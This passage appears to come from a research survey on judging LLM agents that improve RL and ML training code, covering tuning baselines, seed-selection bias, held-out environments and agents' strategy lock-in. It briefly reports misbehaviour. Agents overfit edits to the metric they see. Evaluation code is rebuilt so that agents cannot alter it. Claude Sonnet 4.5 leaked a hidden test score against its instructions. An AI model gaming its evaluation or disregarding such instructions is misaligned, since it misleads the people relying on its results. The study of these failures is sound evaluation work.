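| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | tuned by search | 45.9% | 4.3% |
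| PFDelta (power grids) | tuned by search | 47.9% | 4.6% |

Tuning alone recovered nearly half of the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, and about a tenth on the last three benchmarks. The gain on ATAT was too small for a meaningful comparison. Yet hyperparameter tuning was the strategy Opus used most when it was free to choose.

The agent's two largest gains were on Mars-Bench and PFDelta. On Mars-Bench, it replaced the original object detector with one better suited to the task, which raised the detection score from 16.5 to 30.4. On PFDelta, the gain came from adding a loss term based on the physical error that the benchmark measures. In two of the four runs, the agent found an effective version of this idea and gained about 65%. The other two runs gained about 30%, still far more than tuning alone.

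### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as tuning. Ferreira and colleagues let the classical optimisers change the network's depth and attention pattern, while Zhong and colleagues ruled out all architecture changes. If the settings had included a choice of detectors, TPE could have made the same swap as the agent on Mars-Bench. The agent's advantage there shows that choosing a better model helps, but not that the agent invented a better way to train one. The new loss term on PFDelta is more clearly an algorithmic change.

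The tasks also differ in how much improvement is still available. On autoresearch, the best method improved the starting score by only 1.7%. A five-minute training run may leave little for a new algorithm to gain beyond what good settings provide, or perhaps none of the methods found the right change. On Mars-Bench, a much better detector already existed, so a larger improvement was known to be possible.

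For anyone judging an RL run, what probably matters most is whether the baseline had already been tuned. In Zhong and colleagues' control, DART-Eval and TIDMAD were the only two benchmarks whose published models had untuned settings. They were also the two with clear gains where plain tuning recovered a large share of the gain. Where the original researchers had already run a hyperparameter search, another search had little left to improve. Six benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what you would expect. Autoresearch also fits it, since the default settings in its starting script left TPE plenty of room to improve the results.

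A shortage of trials is a weaker explanation. On autoresearch, TPE completed about 317 trials. On PFDelta, one full evaluation takes three training runs of 1.5 hours each, so 96 GPU-hours allow only about 21 evaluations, and a longer search might have found a larger gain. But CheMixHub's three models train in less than an hour in total, so the restricted agent had time for about 100 evaluations there and still gained only 1.4%.

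RL starting code often resembles the untuned baselines because its settings come from a library or another environment. Good RL settings vary widely between environments, so tuning should often explain a large part of an agent's gain. This is a prediction based on other fields, not a measured result. The evolved programs in Li and colleagues' *RLDiscover* would be a good test because that search started from untuned code.

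### A tuning comparison in RL post-training

*LLMZero* directly compares LLM agents with plain tuning in RL, although its agents don't change the algorithm. They use GRPO to train a four-billion-parameter language model on four sets of questions. After each stage of training, an LLM looks at the training curves, chooses a saved checkpoint and continues from there with new settings. On the chemistry task, for example, one measure of drift from the original model rose sixteenfold without any improvement in the answers, so the LLM raised the penalty on drift fivefold and halved the learning rate.

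The researchers compared the system with a recipe that human practitioners had tuned on other tasks, with eight trials of random search, and with a general-purpose agent built on Claude Code. The table gives test scores in percent.

| Task | Untrained model | Human recipe | Random search | Claude Code agent | LLMZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 16.9 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 37.0 | 40.5 |
| Biomedical questions | 31.6 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 42.6 |
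| Music theory | 51.4 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| General science | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

*LLMZero* also reports relative gains of 6% to 15% over a grid search of eight combinations of the learning rate and the size of the trained adapter. The system used 4,159 to 10,013 GPU-hours per task, while the classical searches used 4,543 to 16,846. A second LLM stopped most of the unpromising training stages early, so the system could start up to 16 stages, compared with eight complete runs for the classical searches.

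The comparison is roughly fair in training time but not in search space. Random search could set the penalty on drift no higher than 0.001, whereas LLMZero's best strategies for chemistry, biomedicine and music theory all raised it above that limit, in one case to 0.01. LLMZero could also lengthen the model's answers during training, which random search could not. LLMZero started from the human recipe, while random search drew every setting afresh. On the biomedical questions, random search did worse than that recipe, so it was a weak control.

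Some of the leads are also small. With 500 test questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, not counting variation between training runs. LLMZero's leads over random search of 1.1 points in chemistry and 2.7 in general science could be due to chance. Its 7.8-point lead in music theory is less likely to be. When the researchers limited the system to eight stages, it scored 37.4 in chemistry, below random search.

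In a further test on music theory, LLMZero could not change settings between stages. It scored 72.8, slightly less than random search at 74.4. Its fixed settings were therefore no better than random draws, and the full system's advantage came from varying the settings during training. A fixed schedule can sometimes provide the same benefit. The researchers applied LLMZero's music-theory schedule unchanged to the other tasks. It scored 41.3 in chemistry and 58.3 in general science, about as well as the full system, but only 36.2 on the biomedical questions.

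The researchers did not compare the agent with a classical search over schedules. Population-based training, a standard method of this kind, trains many copies of a model at once and repeatedly replaces the worst with altered versions of the best. They left it out because even eight copies would have needed 256 GPUs. Without this comparison, the results show that changing settings during RL training can help, but not that an LLM is the best way to choose the changes.

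### Whether agents are good at tuning

If agents mostly tune, it matters whether they do it well. Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, tested this on 30 machine learning programs, three of them RL. The agents could only choose values for listed hyperparameters. They saw the results of a baseline run and then had five trials, each with about a tenth of the usual training. The score for a task is

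$$\frac{\text{final result} - \text{baseline}}{\text{published result} - \text{baseline}},$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the agent matched the result in the original paper or repository.

| Method | Three RL tasks | All 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.821 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.710 | 0.407 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.349 | 0.148 |
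| BOHB variant | 0.260 | 0.018 |
| TPE | 0.192 | −0.113 |
| Random search | 0.124 | −0.034 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.032 | 0.080 |

BOHB combines a model of past results, like TPE's, with early stopping of poor runs. The strongest LLMs did much better than the classical optimisers, particularly in RL. But the scoring rule puts classical methods at a disadvantage because it uses the result of the fifth trial, not the best of the five. If five random search trials scored −0.4, 0.6, 0.1, −1 and −0.2, a user would normally keep the setting that scored 0.6, but the benchmark would record −0.2. An agent that knows which settings worked can repeat or refine them in its last trial. The agents also read the training logs, which the optimisers couldn't use. The commercial models ran only once.

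Huai and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-32B but hid the results of all trials after the baseline. Its score over all 30 tasks fell from 0.148 to 0.052, but its score on the three RL tasks barely changed, from 0.349 to 0.346. On the RL tasks, the model seems to have relied on the baseline run and what it already knew about good RL settings, and to have learned little from its own experiments.

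This helps explain why agents do well here and badly on autoresearch. A classical optimiser has almost nothing to learn from in five trials, so prior knowledge is a large advantage, but in 300 trials it can learn where the good settings are. Ferreira and colleagues' Qwen agent did worse than random search when limited to the 14 settings. It made tiny changes around the starting point, with an average step about a seventh as large as TPE's. A stronger LLM might search more widely, but they didn't test a frontier model under that restriction.

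Many RL agent runs, including those on MLGym's tasks, have closer to five trials than 300. A single random search that short can easily miss a good setting, so a reviewer who uses one as a control should repeat it several times and report the average and spread of the results. Otherwise an agent may look inventive only because the control happened to do badly.

Other agents may tune too little. Au and colleagues report that AIDE often stops after finding a few working solutions, leaving much of its budget unused and the solutions' hyperparameters untuned. They tested one version with added instructions to tune, and another that also changed the search to favour well-tuned programs. At least one of the two versions improved the average score on seven of the nine tabular tasks, by up to 0.388.

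However, the largest gains may not come from tuning. On the task with the gain of 0.388, four of AIDE's ten original runs produced no valid result, and the other six averaged 0.969. If the failed runs count as zero, the original average is 0.581, and adding 0.388 gives 0.969. The same arithmetic reproduces the reported gains on three other tasks. On these four tasks, the new instructions seem to have prevented failures without improving the programs that already worked. The headline figures therefore overstate the study's support for the claim that AIDE loses much by not tuning.

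An agent that tunes poorly can also make its own algorithm look bad. Suppose it submits a new loss that scores 125, and the tuned old algorithm scores 130. The agent has done worse than plain tuning, but the new loss may still be better. To check, the reviewer can tune both programs with the same classical optimiser, giving each the same number of additional trials. If the new loss then reaches 140 while the old algorithm stays at 130, the agent found a better algorithm but tuned it poorly.

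## Checking the gain on new seeds and held-out environments

Equal tuning makes a comparison fair, but the scores can still be misleading because an agent keeps whichever program scored best, and in RL the best score out of many is usually partly luck. Retraining that program on new seeds removes that luck. Testing it in environments the agent never saw shows whether the gain holds elsewhere.

### How picking the best creates a gain

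Suppose an agent tries 20 variants of a PPO program on three seeds each, and none of its edits changes the true average return of 1,000. If the standard deviation between seeds is 100, an average over three seeds has a standard error of 100/√3 = 57.7. The agent submits the variant with the highest average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true mean, so the winner will look about 1.87 × 57.7 = 108 points better than it is. Against an accurately measured baseline of 1,000, the agent would report a gain of 11%.

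In general, with $k$ equally good variants, $n$ seeds each and a standard deviation $\sigma$ between seeds, the expected error is

$$m_k\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the error in points for $\sigma = 100$.

| Variants tried | $m_k$ | One seed each | Three seeds each | Ten seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
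| 5 | 1.16 | 116 | 67 | 37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 154 | 89 | 49 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 187 | 108 | 59 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 225 | 130 | 71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 251 | 145 | 79 |

The error grows slowly with the number of variants, so the first few variants cause most of it. Five variants on three seeds already produce an error of 67 points. Li and colleagues' *RLDiscover* chose its winner from five finalists with three seeds each. If the finalists had been equally good, the winning score would have been too high by about two thirds of the standard deviation between seeds.

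Giving every variant the same seeds doesn't solve the problem. An edit changes how the program uses its random numbers, so a seed that is lucky for one variant can be unlucky for another.

Real variants differ in quality, so the best one's lead is part real improvement and part luck. If the true means of the 20 variants had a standard deviation of 50, the winner would score about 143 points above the average variant. About 61 of those points would be real and 82 would be luck, so the agent would report more than twice the real gain.

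### Fresh seeds, and how many

Retraining the winner on seeds that weren't used to choose it removes this error. Its expected score is then its true mean, however many variants it beat. The baseline should get fresh seeds too. The reviewer should leave the old scores out of the new average, because pooling three old seeds with three fresh ones would keep half the error, or 54 points in the example.

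Fresh seeds remove the bias but leave the noise. With three for each program, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 82 points, so a real gain of 100 could easily disappear. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, each program needs roughly

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

seeds. With $\sigma = 100$, a gain of 200 points takes about four seeds per program, 100 points takes 16, 50 points takes 63 and 25 points takes 252. (The formula is slightly too optimistic for the smallest numbers.) Halving the effect quadruples the seeds.

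If each run takes 15 minutes, as training MLGym's PPO baseline does, 63 seeds for each of two programs would take more than 31 hours. When the gain is small, a reviewer will often have to report that the data can't distinguish the new program from the old one, which is a weaker claim than saying the new program is no better.

### Seed practice in reinforcement learning

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained TRPO on the running robot HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were so far apart that they looked as if they came from different algorithms.

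Eimer and colleagues found that how well a setting appears to work can depend strongly on the seeds used to tune it, so a search can fit its settings to those seeds. They recommend tuning on one set of seeds and testing on another. They also note that papers seldom report either set, so readers cannot tell whether the settings were tuned on the test seeds.

A research agent's test seeds must be separate from its development seeds and inaccessible to the agent. On MLGym, for instance, the final scores come from seeds the agent already used during development. A reviewer can fix this by keeping a second list of seeds outside the agent's workspace and running the submitted code on them.

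Evaluating a program takes several fresh training seeds, but these don't show whether the same agent would find an equally good program next time, because the search itself is random. Eimer and colleagues therefore repeated whole searches. When they tuned 11 of PPO's hyperparameters on Acrobot with PB2, a population-based method, five searches gave an average score of 305 with a standard deviation of 186 (lower is better). DEHB, which tries many settings in short runs and continues the promising ones, gave 71 with a standard deviation of 3. PB2's results varied so much that a single search could have been misleading. Evaluating an agent likewise requires several complete agent runs.

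*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends summarising results with the interquartile mean when there are few runs per task. This measure drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For eight runs scoring 10, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 110 and 900, the mean is 190, which isn't close to any of the scores, while the interquartile mean is about 101. The interquartile mean also varies less from sample to sample than the median, because it uses half of the runs rather than only the middle one or two.

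A bootstrap interval accompanies the summary score. For each task, the bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the existing runs, with replacement. It then recalculates the summary, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The method works best when it pools many tasks. Three seeds on a single task allow only ten different resamples, so the interval can be much too narrow.

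Trimming can also hide the failures of a program that trains successfully in only some runs, like *RLDiscover*'s winner on the pick-and-place task. Someone who plans to train the program once needs to know how often it fails, so the individual scores should be reported alongside any average.

### Environments the agent never saw

New seeds don't change the environment. An agent that spends 50 steps on Breakout may find changes that improve its results there on every seed but have no effect in other environments. DiscoGen, a task generator built by Goldie and colleagues, checks for this by computing the agent's final score on different environments from the ones it develops on.

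One DiscoGen example is an on-policy RL task. The agent has to write two modules, the loss and the network, from empty templates, while the optimiser, the training loop and the other modules are standard code. It can train and test its ideas on Ant, a four-legged robot, and Freeway, a simplified Atari game. Its instructions don't mention the hidden environments. DiscoGen builds the test version of the task only after the agent has finished, using Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object, and Craftax, a survival game. It also rebuilds every file except the two modules from scratch, which wipes out any change the agent made to the evaluation code or the environments.

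The late construction catches errors that development scores would not show, because code fitted to the development data runs well until the environment changes. Goldie and colleagues report that many failed submissions contained such code, for example hard-coded array sizes.

Three open models from 2025 ran with MLGym's agent on a fixed set of tasks from 14 areas of machine learning, five of which involve RL. Each agent made three attempts at each task, with 24 hours and 80 or 100 actions per attempt. Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, combine the tasks' different measures. On each dataset, the better of two entries wins the match, and a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of about 91%. The average rating is always 1,000. The baseline is the standard code with no module replaced.

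| Entry | All tasks: development | All tasks: hidden | Valid runs only: development | Valid runs only: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1129 | 1144 | 1080 | 1153 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1031 | 998 | 1049 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 948 | 928 | 986 | 954 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 | 931 | 885 | 894 |

The baseline leads in every column. In the first two columns, much of the gap between the models comes from failed attempts, since only 52% to 66% of their attempts produced a valid program. The last two columns remove that factor because attempts were repeated until each model had three valid ones. These columns cover a slightly smaller set of tasks.

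There, DeepSeek's agent was nearly level with the baseline on the development datasets. The 95% intervals overlap, and the baseline would win 54% of their matches based on the ratings. On the hidden datasets, the intervals are far apart and the baseline would win 71%, a gap that the development scores alone would not have shown. GPT-OSS did slightly better relative to the other entrants on the hidden datasets than on the development ones. Elo ratings are relative, so they don't measure how much return any agent lost.

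The ratings pool all 14 areas, so they aren't a result about RL specifically. They also don't show that agents fail to improve working code, because these agents had to write their modules from empty templates and often fell short of well-known algorithms. The models were well behind the best models of 2026.

### Selection on hidden scores

Goldie and colleagues report that the programs that did best in development generally transferred badly. They describe two that transferred well, one of them for RL. The agent developed the RL program on Breakout and Freeway, and the held-out environments were Asterix and Space Invaders. The program is a network with two branches, one that detects local patterns in the game grid and one that processes the whole screen at once. It performed exceptionally well on average across all four games.

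This design idea also worked in new environments, but two things weaken the evidence. The researchers picked it because it had transferred well, so its scores on the held-out environments have the same selection problem as development scores. Only testing on another set of environments could remove that problem. Also, all four games come from MinAtar, a suite of miniature Atari games that share a ten-by-ten grid. The printed code reshapes every observation into a ten-by-ten grid with four channels, so it couldn't run on a robot task like Ant. Researchers should state whether "held out" means a similar game or a different kind of problem.

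Hidden scores can also mislead whoever adjusts the agent. In another experiment, Goldie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the agent's prompt 30 times, using one to 30 different tasks. The table gives ratings for new tasks from the same areas of machine learning.

| Tasks used to write the prompt | Development rating | Hidden rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 |
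| 30 | 1047 | 1067 |

On hidden scores, the ratings rise steadily with the number of tasks and the prompt from 30 tasks is clearly ahead, although the prompt from five tasks looks best on development scores.

The prompt from a single task, which happened to be an RL task, became a tuning recipe. It contains instructions to widen the network to 128–192 units, set the entropy coefficient to 0.015–0.025, and raise $\lambda$ to 0.96 or 0.97. It also includes the score on Asterix, one of the hidden games, although Claude had instructions not to reveal them. An environment is no longer hidden if whoever writes the agent's instructions has seen its results.

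### How much of a gain survives: evidence from language tasks

The clearest measurements of how gains shrink outside the loop come from language tasks, not RL. In *Beneath the Diff*, He and colleagues ran autoresearch for 300 iterations on four of them, with Claude Opus 4.7 proposing the edits. They scored the programs at three levels:

- The **in-loop metric** decides whether the loop keeps an edit, and the agent sees it.
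- The **audit metric** uses different tests of the same ability. The agent never sees the scores, but the researchers check them every ten iterations, and some versions of the loop can undo edits when they look bad.
- The **blind metric** uses a third set of tests. The researchers run it once, after the loop has ended, and nothing in the loop can react to it.

On the mathematical reasoning task, for example, the in-loop metric was accuracy on a development set of school word problems. The audit used science questions and harder math problems, and the blind test used a separate set of word problems.

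With plain autoresearch, accuracy on the development problems rose by 11.7 points, from 31.2% to 42.9%. Accuracy on the two audit tests rose by an average of about 4.4 points, or 38% of the development gain. This share ranged from 38% to 49% across the four tasks, so the development gains overstated the held-out gains by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6. On the blind tests, the factor was slightly larger, about 2.2 to 2.9.

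The table compares plain autoresearch with two alternatives. The random version draws its edits from a fixed set that the LLM wrote at the start, so it can't adapt to the results. DAPS is the remedy that He and colleagues propose. The first number in each cell is the in-loop gain and the second is the audited gain, calculated from the published ratios.

| Task | Random edits | Plain autoresearch | DAPS |
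|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (loss reduction, nats per token) | 0.073 → 0.057 | 0.142 → 0.058 | 0.139 → 0.108 |
| Instruction tuning (points) | 4.1 → 3.3 | 8.9 → 4.1 | 8.8 → 7.0 |
| Mathematical reasoning (points) | 5.6 → 4.1 | 11.7 → 4.4 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| Prompt writing (points) | 5.0 → 4.0 | 9.4 → 4.6 | 9.3 → 7.6 |

Autoresearch gained roughly twice as much as random edits inside the loop but barely more on the audit, so most of what the LLM gained by adapting to the score did not generalize beyond it.

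A ratio below 1 might only mean that scores on the audit tests are harder to raise, since a point of win rate in instruction following isn't equivalent to a point on a knowledge test. He and colleagues checked this with edits whose value they knew in advance. Twelve improvements from published training recipes had an average ratio of 0.93, while eight edits designed to exploit the development set averaged 0.11. The published improvements covered only two of the four tasks, but the random edits reached a ratio of at least 0.74 on all four. The audit tests can evidently register most of a real gain.

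### The DAPS remedy

Diversity-aware proposal sampling (DAPS) adds three parts to the loop. In each iteration the LLM proposes several edits, and the first part favours kinds of edit that have been rare lately. It weights each candidate by $1/p$, where $p$ is the share of the last 20 accepted edits in the same category. If half of those edits changed the learning-rate schedule and one in 20 changed the data, a data edit is ten times as likely to be picked as a schedule edit. The second part stores the last 200 accepted edits and rejects any candidate whose description is too similar to one of them.

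The third part compares the in-loop gain with the audited gain every ten iterations. If the gap exceeds a threshold, it restores the last version of the program with an acceptable gap and notifies the LLM of the rollback without revealing the audit scores. On average, this happened fewer than three times per run.

Averaged over the four tasks, plain autoresearch kept 41% of its in-loop gain on the blind tests, and DAPS kept 74%. The first two parts of DAPS alone kept 67% without any access to audit data, and the audit check alone kept 62%, so avoiding repetitive edits helped at least as much as the extra test data. The in-loop gain of DAPS was within 2% of that of plain autoresearch. Its extra computation added about 1.4% to the running time on the one task for which the paper gives a detailed breakdown.

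Longer runs make the problem worse. In a single run of 1,000 iterations on instruction tuning, the audited share fell to 31% for plain autoresearch, compared with 74% for DAPS.

Nobody has tested DAPS on RL, and a loop could satisfy its first part with varied tuning changes alone. Its three levels of scoring carry over to RL more directly. An RL agent could develop on some environments, a program could use others to reject doubtful edits, and the reviewer could keep a last group for one final test. If the agent or its designers revise the program after that test, the last group becomes a development set.

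### What a transfer test can and can't settle

If a program also beats the baseline on fresh seeds in new environments, its gain isn't specific to one environment, but it could still come from tuning. Good settings can carry over, as *LLMZero*'s music-theory schedule did to chemistry and general science, particularly when the starting code's settings were poor everywhere. A reviewer has to run the two-by-two test in the new environments as well before crediting the algorithm.

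Conversely, a failed transfer doesn't prove that the agent only tuned hyperparameters. The switch to imitation learning on *AI4AI-Bench*'s Sokoban task was a large algorithmic change, but it would not transfer to environments where nothing can compute the best move. For someone who only wants to solve Sokoban, that limitation doesn't matter, and held-out boards with fresh seeds are the right test.

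Poor hyperparameter settings can also hide the fact that an algorithm transfers, just as they can hide an improvement in the original environment. The submitted code's scores are useful to someone who plans to run it unchanged, while someone who will tune it anyway needs the scores after equal tuning in the new environment. The two comparisons may often disagree, because the hyperparameters that matter most in RL differ between environments.

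The number of environments limits the conclusion just as the number of seeds does. If a change has no real effect and each environment is a coin toss, the change will come out ahead in both of two held-out environments one time in four. The RL tasks in the fixed DiscoGen set that use MinAtar have only two held-out environments. With eight, the change would come out ahead in at least seven about 3.5% of the time. That figure assumes the results are independent, and eight walking robots that share a simulator probably provide less evidence than eight independent environments.

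## Causes in the agent

Suppose these checks show that an agent on a maze task only tuned its program's hyperparameters. It started with PPO, tried eight entropy coefficients, and stopped with a policy that still rarely found the exit. Four shortfalls could explain why the agent never tried another way of exploring, and each needs a different remedy.

| Shortfall | What the trajectory would show | Intervention that tests it |
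|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't think of an alternative | Plans and notes that mention only settings | Describe another method in words, without code |
| It can't implement the alternative | New code that crashes or never runs, then a return to tuning | Supply working code for the other method |
| It can't tell that its approach is failing | Flat scores that its notes ignore or describe as progress | Show it a diagnosis of the results so far |
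| It knows and doesn't switch | Notes that record the plateau and name an alternative, then another run with new settings | Order it to switch |

The interventions overlap, since an order to switch to a named method supplies the idea, the diagnosis and the decision. If the agent then does better, it could evidently implement the method, but the reviewer can't tell which of the other three it lacked. A reviewer learns more by trying a hint or a diagnosis first.

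### How often agents change strategy

The largest study of this question concerns language-model post-training, where RL is only one of the methods an agent can choose. Lim and colleagues analysed 1,338 trajectories from PostTrainBench, a benchmark that gives an agent a pretrained language model, one GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. The trajectories cover seven tests, four language models and three scaffolds. The researchers counted a training run only if it began to update the model's weights, and found 5,111 such runs across 900 of the trajectories.

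They then compared each run with the next one in the same trajectory, skipping runs whose algorithm they couldn't identify. Only 74 of the 3,557 pairs (2.1%) differed in strategy: 38 in the source of the data, 35 in the kind of training algorithm and one in the sequence of stages. Lim and colleagues call this strategy lock-in, because agents kept their first approach regardless of the results.

| Scaffold | Most common first strategy | Pairs that changed strategy |
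|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | train all the weights (71.9%) | 54 of 1,203 (4.5%) |
| Codex | train a small adapter (89.5%) | 15 of 943 (1.6%) |
| OpenCode | train all the weights (66.4%) | 5 of 1,411 (0.4%) |

The default training approach depended on the agent rather than the task. In all 28 combinations of test and language model, Claude Code was more likely than Codex to start by training all the weights, and Codex was more likely to start with an adapter. If the agents had chosen their approach to suit the task, these preferences should have varied more between tasks. Both defaults are forms of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, so the agents differed more in how many weights they trained than in how the model learned.

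A switch rate of 2.1% isn't necessarily too low. The average trajectory had fewer than four training runs, and an agent whose approach works has little reason to switch. On a test of calling software tools, Claude Code never switched in 171 pairs, and the models it trained averaged 86%. Low switch rates are more worrying when the approach is failing. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, final scores stayed close to zero, yet Claude Code switched in only 10.6% of pairs, Codex in 2.5% and OpenCode in 0.5%.

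The count probably misses some switches, because the researchers could identify the source of the data in only 1,401 pairs. Even among those pairs, changes of source were rare, occurring in 38 (2.7%).

Agents that changed the algorithm had mixed results. All 35 changes came from 16 trajectories, and 15 of the changes were returns to supervised fine-tuning. One agent switched to preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and raised its score on a writing test from about 8% to 16.7%. Another made the same switch, and its score on a similar measure fell from 0.539 to 0.478.

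Other research agents also commit to an approach early. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) classified the reasoning of AIDE, the tree-search scaffold, as exploring different approaches, refining the current one or fixing bugs. Agents did most of their exploring in the first quarter of a run and narrowed their search faster than human competitors on the same Kaggle problems. But a greedy search strategy achieved the largest improvements in that study, so committing early can help.

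### Missing ideas and failed implementations

An experiment in *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate a lack of ideas from an inability to carry them out. The benchmark has 20 tasks taken from published language-model research, with each paper's main contribution removed from its code. A score near 0 means that the agent did no better than the baseline, and a score near 80 means that it matched the paper's solution. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted the tasks twice, once without help and once with a description of the paper's solution.

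| Kind of task | Score without the hint | Score with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Data construction | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Data filtering | 30.9 | 16.9 |
| Data augmentation | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| Loss design | 13.0 | 22.7 |
| Reward design | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Building a scaffold | 36.6 | 21.0 |

Loss and reward design change how a model learns, and without hints the agent did about half as well on them as on the data tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to the data tasks' greater tolerance for error. A model can still learn from a slightly noisy dataset, but a faulty loss can make training collapse.

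The hint raised the loss design score by nearly ten points, so a lack of ideas explains some of the shortfall. But the agent still scored only 23, while Wu and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher following the hint would earn about 80% of the score, so poor implementation probably explains more. On data tasks, the hint lowered the scores because the agent made mistakes when it tried to build the paper's method. Its own simpler methods had worked. In *ResearchGym*'s hinted RL run, the agent also had a sound plan but implemented it incorrectly. Small differences, such as the gain in reward design, may be noise because the 20 tasks are split into six groups.

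The other models had more basic problems on the algorithmic tasks. Once training began, GPT-5 fell into a rapid loop of actions and stopped early. GLM-4.5 sometimes gave its tools the wrong parameters, and Kimi-K2 usually failed to write correct code. An agent with these weaknesses would have good reason to tune a working program rather than replace part of it.

Implementation may be less of an obstacle for newer models. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, Opus 4.6 successfully trained models with the RL algorithm GRPO when told to. However, standard training libraries already include GRPO, so using it takes much less new code than inventing a loss.

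### Failing to notice

An agent can only abandon a failing approach if it reacts to results it didn't expect. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how agents react to unexpected information on general computer tasks, not machine learning. They placed a complete solution in the agent's environment, for example as a file called "solution.sh" in its working directory, and recorded whether the agent came across it and whether it opened, ran or requested it. The table shows the range of results across three LLMs.

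| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in apps) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

An agent might leave such a file alone because it suspects a trap or wants to solve the task itself. Engländer and colleagues used the LLM GLM-4.7 to review the reasoning of two models, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 itself, in runs where the agent ignored the solution. It found no run in which the agent suspected a trap, and on each benchmark it found that the agent stated a preference for its own approach in at most 5% of these runs. Usually the agent never mentioned the solution, or mentioned it briefly and carried on.

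The agents could use the information once something drew their attention to it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37% of runs. Asking it to reflect on its observations when it first found the solution file raised this to 53%, and telling it to run the file raised it to 95%. More reasoning also helped. At its lowest reasoning setting, the model used the solution in only 11% of runs. In RL, the overlooked evidence would be something like a return that hasn't changed for six runs. That is easier to miss than a file labelled as the solution, so these results may understate the problem.

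Agents can also abandon an approach that they have time to finish. In one InnovatorBench run, the agent had 21 hours left but killed a training job that needed about ten hours, to try something that might train faster.

One remedy is to make the agent define failure in advance. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a scaffold for aerospace control problems that requires a hypothesis, an expected mechanism and a numerical failure threshold before every run. This makes it harder for the agent to describe a plateau as progress. But the agent's experiments only change hyperparameter values, so when one fails, it can either try another setting or stop.

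### Knowing and not switching

Lim and colleagues tested whether better information would end the lock-in. They gave Claude Code with Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of practical training advice, and an evaluator agent that diagnosed trained models on request. The agent had to post-train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model for GSM8K (school word problems), HumanEval (programming) and AIME 2025. Each test had three ten-hour runs.

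With this help, the agent closed 75.1% of the gap between the original model and the developer's own instruction-tuned version, compared with 48.6% without it. Of the individual parts of this help, removing the evaluator lowered the figure most, to 56.8%.

In one representative run per test, the agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, the evaluator recommended RL in 11 of its 14 evaluations and told the agent to abandon supervised fine-tuning. The journal also recorded that progress had stalled. The agent wrote RL scripts but never launched them, and trained 14 supervised variants instead.

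In that run, the evaluator used the same LLM as the agent, and the LLM could recognise the plateau and name an alternative when its task was to evaluate. A lack of ideas or a failure to notice the plateau therefore can't explain the run. The agent may have held back because it doubted its untested RL code, but it didn't run the code to check.

The count of 22 to 0 overstates the evidence. Lim and colleagues counted a suggestion again each time the evaluator repeated it, so the 21 refusals represent only a few separate decisions. Some refusals may also have been correct. On AIME, the evaluator proposed a supervised warm-up three times, but in other runs the agent found that the original model could already produce the required answer format. The count also doesn't compare tuning with algorithmic changes, because the execution suggestions included reward shaping, which changes what the model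 learns from.

*LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between knowing and acting in a much simpler setting. An LLM had 50 turns to press buttons with unknown average rewards. Good play requires trying all the buttons before settling on one. Gemma 2 27B tried on average only 65% of the buttons when there were ten, and 45% when there were 20. It rarely tried a new button after the first ten turns.

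The researchers also asked the model to write out UCB, a bandit rule like *RLDiscover*'s that favours buttons with high rewards or few tries, and to calculate each button's value before choosing. The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. In 58% of all turns, the model calculated correctly but then pressed the best button among those it had already tried. It calculated correctly and pressed the right button in only 22% of turns.

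Making the models try every button once at the start greatly improved their results, which suggests that they could use the information once they had it. A bonus for untried buttons during further RL training raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%, so training can at least partly correct the habit of leaving buttons untried.

Pressing an untried button takes one turn, though, while an untried RL algorithm may take hours to write and then fail. A research agent may have learned from its own run that bold changes can waste hours. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of one agent over hundreds of experiments, lists risk aversion after bold failures among the main behaviours of long runs, along with anchoring on early choices and chasing past successes.

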